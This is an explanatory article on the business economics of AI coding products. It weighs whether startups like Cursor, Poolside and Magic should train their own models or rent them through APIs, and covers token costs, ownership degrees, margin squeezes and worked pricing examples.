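# Must AI coding startups train their own models, or can they build on other companies' APIs?

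## AI coding products, the models inside them and the companies that sell both

AI coding products use a large AI model to write, change and test software. The first popular ones, such as GitHub Copilot in 2021, completed the line a programmer was typing. Most of today's are coding agents, which take a task described in plain language and carry it out over many steps, reading files, editing code and running tests. Cursor, one of the best-known makers, says it has moved from completing a few lines to building "AI teammates that you can give real work to". Some agents now keep working without being given each new task. In November 2026 Cognition, the maker of the agent Devin, launched Devin Bots, which can oversee a software project for days or weeks (Shao, 2026, *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent*). Their current jobs include keeping Android apps consistent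 with the iPhone versions and fixing reported bugs, according to Cognition (2026).

Each of these products is built around a foundation model (also "base model"), a large general-purpose AI model that can support many different products. Model providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train foundation models and sell access to them. Application companies sell finished products built around a model, in this case coding tools or agents. The two roles overlap because the model providers also sell coding products.

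### One request through a coding agent

Anthropic's developer documentation uses the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" (a code file) to show how its agent, Claude Code, works. The request first goes to the harness, the software that gives the model tools, context and instructions and runs its steps. The harness combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt, which it sends to the model.

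The model's first reply contains a request to run the project's tests. A model can only produce text, so the harness runs them. Three tests fail, and the harness adds the output to the prompt. The second reply contains a request to read auth.ts and its test file, and the harness supplies both. The third contains an edit to auth.ts and a request for another test run, and this time all three tests pass. The fourth contains only a message telling the developer that the bug is fixed. The loop ends there because the reply has no tool request. A bigger job, such as restructuring a module and updating its tests, can take dozens of tool calls.

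Each of those four calls runs a trained model to answer a request, a process called inference. An application company that rents its model makes the calls through the provider's API, an interface for sending requests to the model, and pays by the token. A token is a small unit of text, often a word or part of one. Providers charge one rate for input tokens, which go into the model, and another for output tokens, which come out.

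Input is the larger part of an agent's bill because of how the agent loop works. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains that OpenAI's agent Codex sends the whole history again with every call, including all earlier tool requests and their results. If the first prompt has *p* tokens and each step adds *d* more, then *n* calls send *np* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens in total, which grows with the square of the number of steps. For example, in a hypothetical task with a first prompt of 10,000 tokens, 5,000 more at each step, and 40 calls, the last prompt is 205,000 tokens long, but the 40 prompts total 4.3 million.

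Providers reduce this cost with caching. When a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the previous one, the provider can reuse its earlier computation and charge less for the repeated part. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic charges $0.25 per million tokens of cached input, 2.5% of the standard $10 price. Storing text in the cache for five minutes costs 25% more than standard input. At those rates, the input for the invented task costs $43 without caching and about $3.60 with it. To get these savings, the harness must keep the start of the prompt unchanged. Bolin describes a bug in which Codex lost the cache because it listed its tools in an inconsistent order.

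The harness also has to keep the prompt within the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call. When a conversation gets too long, both Codex and Claude Code replace the older part with a summary, which may omit instructions from early in the session.

The number of tokens an agent uses varies a great deal. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* tested eight leading models on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software problems, and found that agent tasks used about 1,000 times as many tokens as chatting about code. Two runs at the same task could differ by a factor of 30. The developer may see little of this cost. Cursor's subscriptions, for instance, start at $20 a month, while the application company pays for a rented model at every step.

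### How a model comes to exist

A model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. Providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private and sell only access to the models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run the model and train it further under a licence.

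Training has two broad stages. Pre-training, the more expensive one, runs the model over a very large body of text and code. Post-training then shapes the model for its tasks, often through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Code suits RL because a computer can check much of the result by running tests.

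The model and the harness are separate pieces of software. Codex, OpenAI's harness, can send its calls to any address that accepts requests in the right format, so it can run other companies' models, as InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) points out. The separation is incomplete, because Codex also carries different written instructions for different models, but it still lets a company build its own harness and leave the choice of model open.

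### Four degrees of ownership

That choice ranges from owning no part of the model to building all of it. The table shows four points in that range, what the application company controls at each, and what it still needs from others.

| Degree | Price | Availability | Behaviour | Weights | Still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Renting through an API | The provider sets it | The provider can limit or end access | Company controls instructions, tools and context | None | One provider |
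| 2. Renting from several providers and routing | Company chooses among providers' prices | Another provider's model can step in | Company controls instructions, tools, context and choice of model | None | Several providers |
| 3. Post-training an open-weight model | Company bears the cost of post-training and running | Company keeps its own copy | Company can retrain the model | Company holds a copy under a licence | Maker of the base model, licence, chips, cloud |
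| 4. Pre-training from scratch | Company bears the cost of all training and running | Company keeps its own copy | Company shapes the model from the start | Company owns them | Chips, cloud, capital |

At degree 1 the company needs no chips or training staff, and it gets a better model whenever its provider releases one. It can shape the model's output only by deciding what goes into the prompt and what happens to the reply.

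Degree 2 adds routing, which means sending each request to whichever of several models suits it best for quality and price. Either the user or software can choose the model. By mid-2025 GitHub Copilot let its customers pick between OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Contrary Research. *The Self-Trained Model Race in AI Coding Tools*, a survey from April 2026, reports that Augment Code gave up training its own models and uses software to route between rented ones. Routing works best between tasks, because switching models in the middle of one loses the cache. In the invented example above, switching at the fortieth call would raise the input cost of that call from about 11 cents to more than $2 at the same rates.

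At degree 3, the company starts from weights that someone else has pre-trained. Cursor's Composer 2.5, for example, builds on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further on code, then applied reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of Cursor's harness. (The further training on code resembles pre-training, but it belongs here rather than at degree 4 because it starts from finished weights.) No supplier can switch off the model, because the company has its own copy of the weights. But the company has to follow the licence, and it depends on others to publish a stronger base model if it wants one. It also needs somewhere to run the model. Cursor used the hosting company Fireworks AI for the previous version, Composer 2.

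A company at degree 4 doesn't depend on another company's base model, but it still depends on other suppliers. Poolside, a startup that trains its own coding models from scratch, relied on Nvidia for chips and on Amazon's cloud to reach large customers when Contrary Research profiled it in 2025. Much bigger companies also depend on suppliers. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to buy computing from SpaceX, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*, although SpaceX competes with it in AI models.

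A single product can use models at more than one degree. The April 2026 survey found that Copilot used a model adapted from OpenAI's for simple code completion, and general models from OpenAI and Anthropic for its agent features. Cursor's harness runs Claude and GPT models as well as Composer. A degree therefore describes a model inside a product, and a company is "at degree 3" if that is the furthest it has gone with any of its models.

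### The companies

The same few names come up often in discussions of this market. The descriptions below are current as of early December 2026 unless marked with an earlier date.

- Cursor is a code editor and agent made by Anysphere, which launched it in 2023. It is at degree 3, has begun training models from scratch, and has belonged to SpaceX since August 2026.
- Cognition sells Devin, an agent that Cognition describes as planning, writing, testing and shipping code on its own. It is still a separate company and announced a new funding round on December 3. It also bought the code editor Windsurf, which now goes by the name Devin Desktop, as DevTools Review's *Windsurf Is Now Devin Desktop* (2026) explains. Its newest model, SWE-2.1, puts it at degree 3: according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Developer tools*, Cognition trained it with reinforcement learning on an open-weight base from Moonshot AI.
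- Replit and Lovable serve people who may not be programmers at all. Their customers describe an app and the product writes it, a practice that goes by the name "vibe coding". Dina (2026), in *Emergent hits $1.5bn as vibe coding mints another unicorn*, counted both among the rivals of a younger company, Emergent, in July.
- GitHub Copilot comes from GitHub, the code-hosting service that Microsoft has owned since 2018.
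- Poolside, which two software executives, Jason Warner and Eiso Kant, founded in 2023, is at degree 4. In July 2026 it released Laguna S 2.1, a model that it took from the start of training to launch in under nine weeks, as it reports in Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026).
- Magic, founded in 2022, also develops its own models, with an emphasis on very long context windows. Its LTM-2-mini, from August 2024, could take in 100 million tokens, or about 10 million lines of code. Contrary Research's profile, which runs to May 2025, mentions no later model.
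- Claude Code and Codex are the model providers' own agents, from Anthropic and OpenAI respectively. Google has one called Jules, which Fortune (2026) lists with them and Copilot as the competition SpaceX had in view when it bought Cursor.

### What "must" can mean

Must a startup that sells coding tools move to degree 3 or 4, or can it stay at degree 1 or 2 and build on other companies' APIs? People who argue about this often mean different things by "must", and the answer may depend on the meaning.

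People who say AI coding startups must train their own models may mean that a company without its own model will fail. Evidence for this would be companies going out of business, or losing their customers, because they rented models through other companies' APIs. A company that rents its model and stays in business on thin profits would be evidence against it.

People who say a startup "must" own a model may also mean that it can't earn a good margin by renting one, even if investors keep it alive. The usual measure is gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for a coding product is mostly inference or API fees. Revenue is often reported as annualized revenue, or run rate, which is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a year. A young company can have a fast-growing run rate and a poor gross margin at the same time. Companies that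 rent models also risk a margin squeeze, in which a supplier that competes with its customer leaves too small a gap between its wholesale and retail prices for the customer to cover its costs. Here the wholesale price is the API fee, and the retail price is what the model provider charges for its own coding agent.

The remaining sense is independence, meaning that a company can decide what to sell, to whom and at what price without the consent of a supplier that may also be a rival. A profitable company still lacks independence if one provider could shut down its product by ending access. Training its own models makes a company only partly independent, because it may come to depend on whoever supplies the chips and the money.

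## The case for owning the model and the case for renting it

Most people who publicly argue that a coding startup must own its model run companies that train models, and several made the argument close to a large funding round. People who argue for renting tend to have a stake too. These stakes are a good reason to separate each argument's assumptions from its supporters' confidence, but not to dismiss either side.

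### Why Poolside, Magic and Cursor chose to train

Poolside's founders began in 2023 by arguing for specialisation. Kant told The Information that year, while the company was raising $126 million, that a general-purpose model might know more about butterfly anatomy but Poolside's would have "significantly more knowledge in the areas of STEM". He said in mid-2026, in Latent Space's *Inside the Model Factory*, that the company was founded on the beliefs that language models would keep getting more capable and that reinforcement learning would do the most to improve them. These are all beliefs about how to build a better model, and none of them depends on suppliers behaving badly.

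Eric Steinberger, Magic's chief executive, said in Sequoia Capital's *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic's Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI* (September 2024) that he saw no reason for a provider to keep selling API access in a market this valuable. If an API customer grew into a $100 billion company, the provider would "just build that company internally". It could double the API price for its next model, launch its own product and undercut everyone who depended on the API.

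The interviewer asked why this would differ from cloud computing, where large companies have built their businesses on rented servers. Steinberger replied that Netflix, Airbnb and Uber are much harder to build than a chat interface. He said "a couple guys" had built Magic's own application.

Steinberger made this forecast before Anthropic launched Claude Code, and he had a financial interest in being right. His company, Magic, had raised a "giant" sum that he could not yet disclose, and the interviewer's firm lists Magic among its companies. He also said that the danger of not owning a model was good for Magic, because it gave investors a reason to fund companies like his.

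Cursor came to training more gradually. In May 2025 its chief executive, Michael Truell, said on a podcast that the company "definitely didn't expect to be doing any of our own model development", according to the quote collection Lenny Distilled. By then every "magic moment" in Cursor involved a custom model. These models did specific jobs such as autocomplete, and *The rise of Cursor*, from Lenny's Newsletter, describes them as complementing foundation models. Later that year Cursor launched its first agent model, Composer, and stressed its speed. In a post quoted by Tessl, the company wrote that developers often want "the smartest model that can support interactive use".

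Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, also argued in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a specialized model can be cheaper to serve. A model's weights can hold only so much information. Cursor needs its model for only one task, software engineering inside Cursor, so it can devote all of that capacity to the task and serve a smaller model. Cassano said Composer's price was about a tenth of the price of Opus, one of Anthropic's strongest models.

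On January 5, 2026, Truell held what one employee called an "emergency" meeting and announced that Cursor needed to build its own model, according to *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell* (2026). Cursor already had Composer by then, which suggests that adapting an open-weight model had not settled its worry about suppliers. In April, Cursor announced its partnership with SpaceX, saying that each increase in computing power had produced a more capable model and that it could not get enough. It had been raising money that spring but dropped the round because of the deal, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

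### What the ownership argument assumes

The full argument for owning a model has five premises:

1. The model supplies most of what customers pay for.
2. A supplier can squeeze the price or deny access.
3. A supplier can enter the market and take the revenue.
4. A better agent needs changes to the weights, made with data that only the product sees.
5. A startup can train a model that is good enough.

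Truell has offered some support for the claim about value. In *A conversation with Cursor on building coding agents for professional developers*, an undated interview on Anthropic's website, he said that much of an agent's ability to take on whole tasks "now arrives inside the models themselves", so each new model makes new things possible in the product. The interview promotes Anthropic, but Truell runs an application company and has reason to stress what the application adds.

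Warp's *The problem with hypergrowth AI startups* proposes measuring the application's share by subtracting model fees from revenue. By that measure, a company with $100 million in revenue that sends $90 million to model suppliers has added little to the intelligence it resells. Warp sells a coding tool itself, and under its test a startup that prices below cost to win users will look as if it adds nothing, even if those users would pay more. A more telling test would be to put the same model in two products, and two models in the same product, and see which change makes customers leave.

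There is now little doubt that suppliers can deny access. Anthropic cut off Windsurf while Windsurf was in talks to sell itself to OpenAI. OpenAI's startup fund gave Cursor its first $8 million in 2023, according to Fortune (2025). But after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI made plans to stop supplying Cursor directly on November 12, 2026, according to *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026). It is still unclear how much harm such cutoffs do. If another model takes over and customers barely notice, losing access matters little.

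Large customers also have some power over their suppliers. In an interview on StationLM, Truell said Cursor accounted for a "really high double digit percent" of a supplier's API revenue. In August 2025, he said at OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 that Cursor would make it the default model in place of Claude. The Information took this as a sign that application companies were gaining influence. A startup with a hundredth of Cursor's sales could not expect the same treatment.

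Suppliers have also entered the market. By February 2026 Claude Code's run rate was $2.5 billion, about half a billion more than Cursor's. But a supplier can gain a lot of revenue in a growing market without taking it from anyone, and Cursor was still growing quickly in April, according to Kevin Kwok's essay *Cursor and SpaceX* (kwokchain, 2026). To tell whether one product is taking the other's customers, we would need to know how many switch and whether they do so for the model, the price or the harness. Owning a model would not remove the competitor, but the startup would stop paying it fees and might be able to match its price.

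Cassano says a good prompt may not be enough without changing the model's weights, because some of the tools in Cursor's harness are hard to describe briefly. Training can teach a model to use them without a description. Cursor also looks for signs that users were happy or unhappy with the model's work, and can ship an updated model every few hours. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, a hosting company that sells this kind of training, said in the same interview that every application company should consider it. Cassano was a little more careful, recommending it to companies that use a lot of tokens and have a product to train against.

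The premise looks weaker where it relies on data that "only the product sees." People must use a model before they can give feedback on it, so usage data can only improve a model that is already good. For practice tasks, Cassano pointed to the code on GitHub, which is available to everybody. Anthropic and OpenAI also now have their own coding agents to learn from. A startup could test the premise by comparing its adapted model with a well-prompted rented one on its users' real tasks.

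Whether a startup can train a model that is "good enough" depends on what the model has to do. Steinberger argued in 2024 that a company needs enough computing power to build AGI, but that having much more would not get it there much sooner. He conceded that if the price turned out to be $100 billion, Magic would not have the money, "and that's it". Cursor's experience fits this argument poorly, since it kept getting better models from more computing power and kept wanting more. But Cursor's Composer 2.5 rivalled GPT-5.5's coding abilities at a lower price, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Kwok distinguishes building "budget models with better margins" from competing with the best models.

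The conclusion changes a good deal if only some of the premises hold.

| What holds | What follows |
|---|---|
| Suppliers can squeeze or deny access, but good alternatives exist | Use several suppliers and keep an open-weight model ready; training is optional |
| Training on the product's data helps, and the startup's model is good enough for routine work | Adapt an open-weight model to save money; keep renting the strongest models |
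| The model is most of the value and suppliers compete, but the startup can't train a good enough model | Training won't save the company; it needs a partner, a buyer or a different product |
| All five hold, and "good enough" means close to the best | The startup should own its model |

Even in the last case, the startup would have to train from scratch only if nobody offered an open-weight model worth starting from. That was easier to believe in 2023 than it is now, because Cursor and Cognition have both built on Moonshot AI's models.

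A company can use its own model to fix its margins and still depend on outside suppliers. Warp's example company has $100 million in revenue and $90 million in model fees. If its own model took over half of that usage at a tenth of the cost, the bill would fall to $49.5 million ($45 million in fees and $4.5 million for its own model). Gross margin would rise from 10% to about 50%, before any spending on training. But outside suppliers would still handle the other half of its usage, probably including the hardest tasks.

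### What the renting argument assumes

A TechCrunch article from September 2025 gave the renting side an analogy. Model providers could end up "selling coffee beans to Starbucks", supplying an ingredient while the application company keeps the customer. Scott Raney of the investment firm Redpoint Ventures had made a related point in June, in Reuters' *AI startups revolutionize coding industry, leading to sky-high valuations* (2025), saying that in many cases success is "less about who's got the best technology" than about who uses and sells it best. Redpoint had invested in both Sourcegraph, which sells coding tools, and Poolside, so it stood to gain from either strategy.

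This side of the argument has four premises:

1. Models are substitutes, and a given level of ability gets cheaper.
2. Better models soon overtake a private one.
3. Money spent on training is lost to the product.
4. Customers pay for the harness, integration and trust.

Application companies switch models readily. Cursor moved its default to Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 because it was a "big jump", after running its own evaluations, trying the model internally and comparing it with others on live users. Developers switch too. Tunguz, an investor, notes that weekly use of xAI's models had fallen 90% from its peak by April 2026 because of competition from other American and Chinese models. In the same figures, Anthropic had more than 100 times xAI's volume. Swapping models seems easy, and a company can do it without losing customers if the new one works about as well. But models aren't necessarily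 equally good, and a renter may have only one or two acceptable suppliers for the hardest work.

The claim about falling prices also needs qualifying. The Information reported in August 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had mostly held their prices steady for a couple of years, and that this was hurting Cursor and other customers. A given level of ability could still have become cheaper, because a better model at the old price gives more for the money. But a startup that rents its model saves money only if its users will accept last year's level of ability. It would help to measure the price of completing a fixed set of coding tasks over time, and the share of users' requests that go to cheaper models when stronger ones are available.

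Private models can fall behind. Truell said in 2025 that "no matter what entrenchment you build, you can be leapfrogged", and although he was talking about the whole market, the remark applies to models too. Cursor released Composer, Composer 1.5 and Composer 2 in less than six months, so a company that trains its own models should probably treat training as a recurring cost. Falling behind is less of a problem for a company that adapts open-weight models, because it can move to a stronger base when somebody releases one. A model that is no longer among the best can also still do routine work cheaply. The financial case for training depends on how long a private model saves money before it needs replacing, and whether those savings cover the cost of training it.

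Training also takes people and money from the rest of the company. Cassano said that Cursor used Fireworks to run its models during training because it has "finite engineers like everybody else". Engineers who train models are also unavailable to improve the product. Replit had dropped its own training plans by June 2025. Magic had raised nearly $500 million since 2023 and told investors to expect a leading coding model in summer 2024, but a year later it had not launched a product, according to Reuters. Money spent on API fees can't go toward the product either, so the cost of training has to be compared with the cost of renting. If companies that train ship fewer improvements and keep fewer customers than similar companies that rent, then training does take more away from the product.

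The claim that customers pay for the harness is the hardest of the four to judge. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that some firms were bypassing both products for open-source harnesses that cut their AI coding bills by up to 97%. The harness can therefore greatly affect cost, but these firms got theirs free, which is a bad sign for companies hoping to charge for one. It also lends some support to Steinberger's remark that the application is easy to build. Integration with a company's systems may be harder to copy, and it would be evidence of this if customers stayed after a rival offered the same model for less. Trust doesn't necessarily favour the application company, since customers may also care whose model handles their code. Kant expects companies and countries to choose the model provider they trust most.

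A startup can't rely on just one of these premises. If models are interchangeable but customers won't pay for the harness, a startup that rents models is safe from its suppliers but exposed to competition from every other company that rents them. If customers value the harness but only one provider's model is good enough, that provider can take much of the value through its fees. The premises that private models fall behind and that money spent on training is lost are reasons not to train, but they don't show that renting is safe.

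### The view that neither choice helps

In 2024 Steinberger also made the bleaker prediction that the value would go to the companies that build AGI and the companies that make the hardware, and "never" to the application level. For Magic this was a reason to build models. If he is right, renting will fail for a startup that can't build models at the necessary scale, and training a modest one won't help.

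Kwok argued similarly in April 2026 that a leading coding company eventually needs both the model and the product, because each improves the other. The harness fills gaps in the model, what the company learns from users goes into the next round of training, and the better model lets the product do more. Cursor was doing very well, and Kwok found it strange that everyone still wondered whether it was "the walking dead". He concluded that Cursor had to train its own models, but that competing with the best would cost billions. The alternative to the SpaceX deal was to raise $2 billion, which would still have left Cursor far behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

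On this view, a startup should become a model provider, join one, or sell something that depends less on the model. Poolside's founders also expect models to absorb a great deal. As an example of the last option, one of them, Kant, told the journalist Alex Konrad (2025) that reporters are safer than they think because people tell them things that nobody else knows. A coding startup with private knowledge of its customers' systems might be similarly protected, although a customer could give a model provider's agent access to the same systems.

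Much depends on how concentrated the market becomes. Steinberger was talking about markets where a single company earns a great deal of revenue, and said renting might be fine where revenue is more spread out. In 2025, Truell expected one dominant winner in AI coding, and a provider has the most to gain from competing with its customers in that kind of market. The bleak view would be harder to defend if several independent companies kept their customers and earned good margins for years while the providers' own agents improved. Startups continuing to lose ground even with good models of their own would support it.

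Cursor's sale is evidence for both sides. SpaceX agreed to a price of $60 billion for an application company whose Composer models started from other people's open weights, so there was a lot of value at the application level. But Cursor sold because it could not get enough computing power on its own, as we would expect if Kwok is right.

The bleak view leaves out the possibility that neither the providers nor the startups capture the value. If open-weight models stay nearly as good as the best private ones, competition could push down prices for models and for thin products built around them, which would benefit the developers who use them. Poolside began publishing its weights in 2026, and Kant told Latent Space that how to build a business on open models was a "big open-ended question".

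## How a model supplier's prices can squeeze the products built on it

A startup that rents its model usually pays for each token but charges its customers a flat monthly price. Flat pricing suits most software because an extra hour of use costs the seller almost nothing, but an extra hour with a coding agent can cost a lot. According to *The Self-Trained Model Race in AI Coding Tools*, a heavy user of Claude models in Cursor could cost the company more in API fees in a day than the $20 they had paid for the month.

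In June 2025, Cursor replaced the 500 monthly requests in its $20 plan with credits that ran down according to the tokens used. One user went through 30% of the month's allowance in 90 minutes, and a team used up a $7,000 annual subscription in a day. Temkin reported in *High costs and thin margins threatening AI coding startups* (2025) that Cursor was passing on the higher cost of Anthropic's latest Claude model, particularly to its most active users. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, apologised for explaining the change badly, and the company gave refunds.

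A startup can pass on its costs like this as long as no one else offers its customers the same thing for less, but Cursor's own suppliers often did.

### When the supplier sells a rival product

Suppose a startup sells its product at a retail price *p*. For each customer, it pays the supplier *w* for tokens at wholesale prices and spends *c* on everything else, such as support and hosting. The startup loses money if *p* is below *w* + *c*. Normally it could raise *p*, but if the supplier sells a similar product, the supplier's retail price limits what the startup can charge. The supplier then controls both *p* and *w*. In a margin squeeze, the gap between them is smaller than *c*, so even a startup as efficient as the supplier will lose money.

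A startup can escape the price squeeze if its product is good enough to charge more for, or if its harness does the same work with fewer tokens, but not if it is only as good as the supplier.

A supplier can squeeze the companies that build on its product without meaning to harm anyone. The economist Joseph Spengler explained one reason in *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (1950). If two companies in a supply chain both have market power, each adds its own markup, and the customer pays more than if one company owned both stages. Economists call this double marginalization.

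For example, suppose that 100 − *p* people will buy a product at a price of *p* dollars, and that it costs $20 to make. A single company that makes and sells it does best by charging $60. It sells 40 and makes a profit of $1,600. If one company makes the product and another sells it, the maker does best with a wholesale price of $60, and the seller then does best with a retail price of $80. Only 20 people buy it. The maker earns $800 and the seller $400, so together they earn a quarter less than the single company would, and customers pay a third more.

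A model provider pays only the computing cost of the tokens its own coding agent uses. A startup pays the provider's markup on the same tokens, then has to add its own margin. So the provider can profitably charge a price the startup can't match. A startup that runs its own model also avoids the markup, which is the main reason owning a model might improve margins.

The provider's advantage is smaller when computing power is scarce, because it loses a sale if it gives its own subscribers tokens it could have sold through its API. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, makes this point about Anthropic's and OpenAI's subscriptions.

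### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, three companies sell the same coding agent for $200 a month, and a heavy user consumes $1,000 of tokens at the provider's list price.

- A startup that rents the model at list price pays $1,000 for the tokens and loses $800.
- The model provider, whose computing costs 40% of list price, pays $400 and loses $200.
- A startup whose own model costs a tenth of list price to run pays $100 and gains $100.

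These results leave out *c* and the cost of training. They also assume that customers like the startup's own model as much as the provider's.

Most subscribers use much less. Suppose a light user consumes $100 of tokens at list price. The average monthly result per subscriber then depends on how many of them are heavy users:

| Heavy users | Startup renting at list price | Model provider | Startup with its own model |
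|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$100 | +$160 | +$190 |
| 10% | +$10 | +$124 | +$181 |
| 20% | −$80 | +$88 | +$172 |
| 50% | −$350 | −$20 | +$145 |
| All | −$800 | −$200 | +$100 |

The renting startup loses money once more than one subscriber in nine is a heavy user, while the provider loses money only above four in nine. In general, if tokens cost a seller a fraction *k* of list price, a plan priced at *p* breaks even when the average subscriber uses *p*/*k* worth of tokens at list price. On a $200 plan, that is $200 for the renting startup, $500 for the provider and $2,000 for the startup with its own model.

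In the 20% row, the provider makes $88 per subscriber on a plan that loses the renting startup $80. The provider is squeezing the startup without selling the plan as a whole at a loss.

The mix of users also depends on the usage limits that each company sets. In WIRED's *Cursor launches a new AI agent experience*, Ronald Mannak, founder of a startup that makes AI tools for Apple developers, said the choice of coding tool came down largely to which had the most generous rate limit. If many heavy users choose this way, a startup that matches the model provider's limits will attract the customers it loses the most money on. If it sets tighter limits, it will earn more per subscriber but lose its heaviest users.

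### What a $200 plan buys

Cursor's internal analysis found that a $200 Claude Code plan could use up to $2,000 of computing a month in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*, which summarises the original report in Forbes. The widely repeated figure of $5,000 a month, from early 2026, is often described as Cursor's estimate, but it came from someone else who had seen analyses of the spending.

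Forbes's sources called the $5,000 "compute", which sounds like Anthropic's cost. Alderson, in *No, it doesn't cost Anthropic 5k per Claude Code user*, argues that it was the list price of the tokens. Hosting companies were charging around a tenth of Claude Opus 4.6's price for open-weight models that Alderson took to be about the same size. On that basis, the heaviest users would each cost Anthropic about $500 a month. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so the $500 is a guess, but I think Alderson is probably right that the $5,000 was the list price.

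In June 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis tested the plans by running long coding tasks until it hit the weekly limits. A $200 plan bought up to $14,000 of tokens at API prices from OpenAI and about $8,000 from Anthropic, according to TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026). That headline also treats list price as cost, but SemiAnalysis's own cost estimates were much lower. *OpenAI和Anthropic的订阅模式正在暴露出尖锐的成本压力*, by the Chinese writer 科技刀哥 (2026), reports SemiAnalysis's finding that Anthropic stops making a gross profit on its top plan when a subscriber uses about 10% of the allowance, and OpenAI at about 5.7%. In both cases, the subscriber has used roughly $800 of tokens at list price for $200 of revenue, which implies that computing costs about a quarter of list price.

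Parekh reports that Anthropic has told partners its gross margin on existing models is around 75%, which also implies a cost of about a quarter of revenue. Tech Trenches' *The $50 Billion Utility* gives an older figure of 40% for 2025, which implies a higher cost, but that figure would include Anthropic's cheap subscriptions as well as its API sales.

The 40% in the worked example may therefore be too high. At 25%, the provider would lose $50 on the heavy user instead of $200, and at Alderson's 10% it would make $100. The renting startup would still lose $800, because its loss depends on the price it pays, not what the tokens cost to compute.

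In October, *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) described a more careful test by SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis sent prompts that isolated one type of token at a time, such as cached input or output, and tracked how far each plan's usage meter moved. A $200 OpenAI plan ran out after about $2,897 worth of GPT-6 Astra. A $200 Anthropic plan covered about $2,485 worth of Fable 5.1, which could use only half of the allowance, leaving the other half for other models. For the cheaper models that both companies market for everyday work, Anthropic's plans were worth about five times as much as OpenAI's.

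Cursor's $200 plan includes $400 of usage at API prices plus a bonus, according to Amplifying. So $200 buys a developer several times more tokens from either provider than from Cursor.

The models and their prices changed between June and October, so the figures for those months don't show that the subsidy collapsed. But OpenAI did halve the tokens in its $200 plan around the end of September. Providers can also change the limits quietly. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI宣布GPT-6提速50%，额度却被锤只有Claude的1/5*, one of three identical subscriptions that SemiAnalysis bought had an allowance about 20% lower than the others, and the provider confirmed that the account was part of a small experiment.

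These tests measure the most a subscriber can use. Average use matters more to a whole business, and the evidence on it conflicts. Alderson cites Anthropic's own data from the time of Opus 4.6, when the average Claude Code developer used about $6 of tokens a day at list price, or $180 a month. A startup charging $200 a month could just about cover that, but one charging $20 could not. Megalaa and colleagues estimate that subscriptions bring in about 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take up over 40% of the computing it uses to serve customers. If so, Anthropic earns at most about a sixth as much per unit of computing from subscribers as from other customers. A startup that paid what those other customers pay and charged what subscribers pay would spend around six dollars on tokens for every dollar it took in. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that the squeeze extends well beyond a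 few extreme users.

Megalaa and colleagues think the subsidies can still make sense as a way to win customers. They attribute Codex's recent growth partly to OpenAI's generous usage-limit resets.

### Gross margins at coding startups

Margins were poor across the market in 2025. A person close to Windsurf told Temkin that its gross margins were "very negative". Nicholas Charriere, the founder of Mocha, a smaller rival, said margins on all the code-generation products were "either neutral or negative", and thought their variable costs were within 10% to 15% of one another. We would expect similar costs if they were all buying from the same few suppliers. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, considered building a model but decided against it because of the expense. The person close to Windsurf said the company put itself up for sale partly to get a good price before its suppliers could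 undermine it.

Estimates of Cursor's gross margin are harder to reconcile. The investment firm Foundamental estimated in 2025 that Cursor was paying Anthropic about $650 million a year against $500 million in annualized revenue, a gross margin of −30%. *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, which Asplund wrote for the research firm Sacra after the deal in June 2026, gives an undated figure of about −20%. Yet Sacra's profile of Cursor reports a slight gross profit by April 2026, with large enterprise accounts profitable and individual developers still loss-making. The Next Web (2026) also reported a slight gross profit that month.

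The most likely explanation is that the −20% describes an earlier period, although the two figures might also count costs differently. A change in Cursor's mix of customers could account for much of the gap. Enterprises made up about 60% of its revenue by April. As an illustration, if Cursor had a margin of +40% on enterprises and −60% on individuals, its overall margin would rise from −20% to zero as enterprises grew from 40% to 60% of revenue, even with the same models and prices.

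The Next Web credits the improvement to Composer and to cheaper models from outside suppliers. Both probably helped, but they came at the same time as the shift towards enterprises, so it's hard to say how much of Cursor's recovery came from having its own model. Gross margin also excludes the cost of training that model.

Enterprise accounts are probably more profitable because a company that buys seats for all its programmers brings in many light users. A startup that rents its model might therefore escape the squeeze if it can win these accounts.

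### Why bills rose while models got cheaper

Erik Nordlander, a partner at Google Ventures, told Temkin in 2025 that inference would never again be as expensive as it was then. That was a reasonable expectation for a given level of ability. According to Stanford figures cited in *The Self-Trained Model Race in AI Coding Tools*, the cost of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell by a factor of 280 in 18 months.

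Startups' bills rose anyway, partly because their products used far more tokens. Cursor's agent usage grew 15-fold in a year, which would have raised the bill by half even if token prices had fallen by 90%. An agent task also takes 5 to 30 times as many tokens as a code completion.

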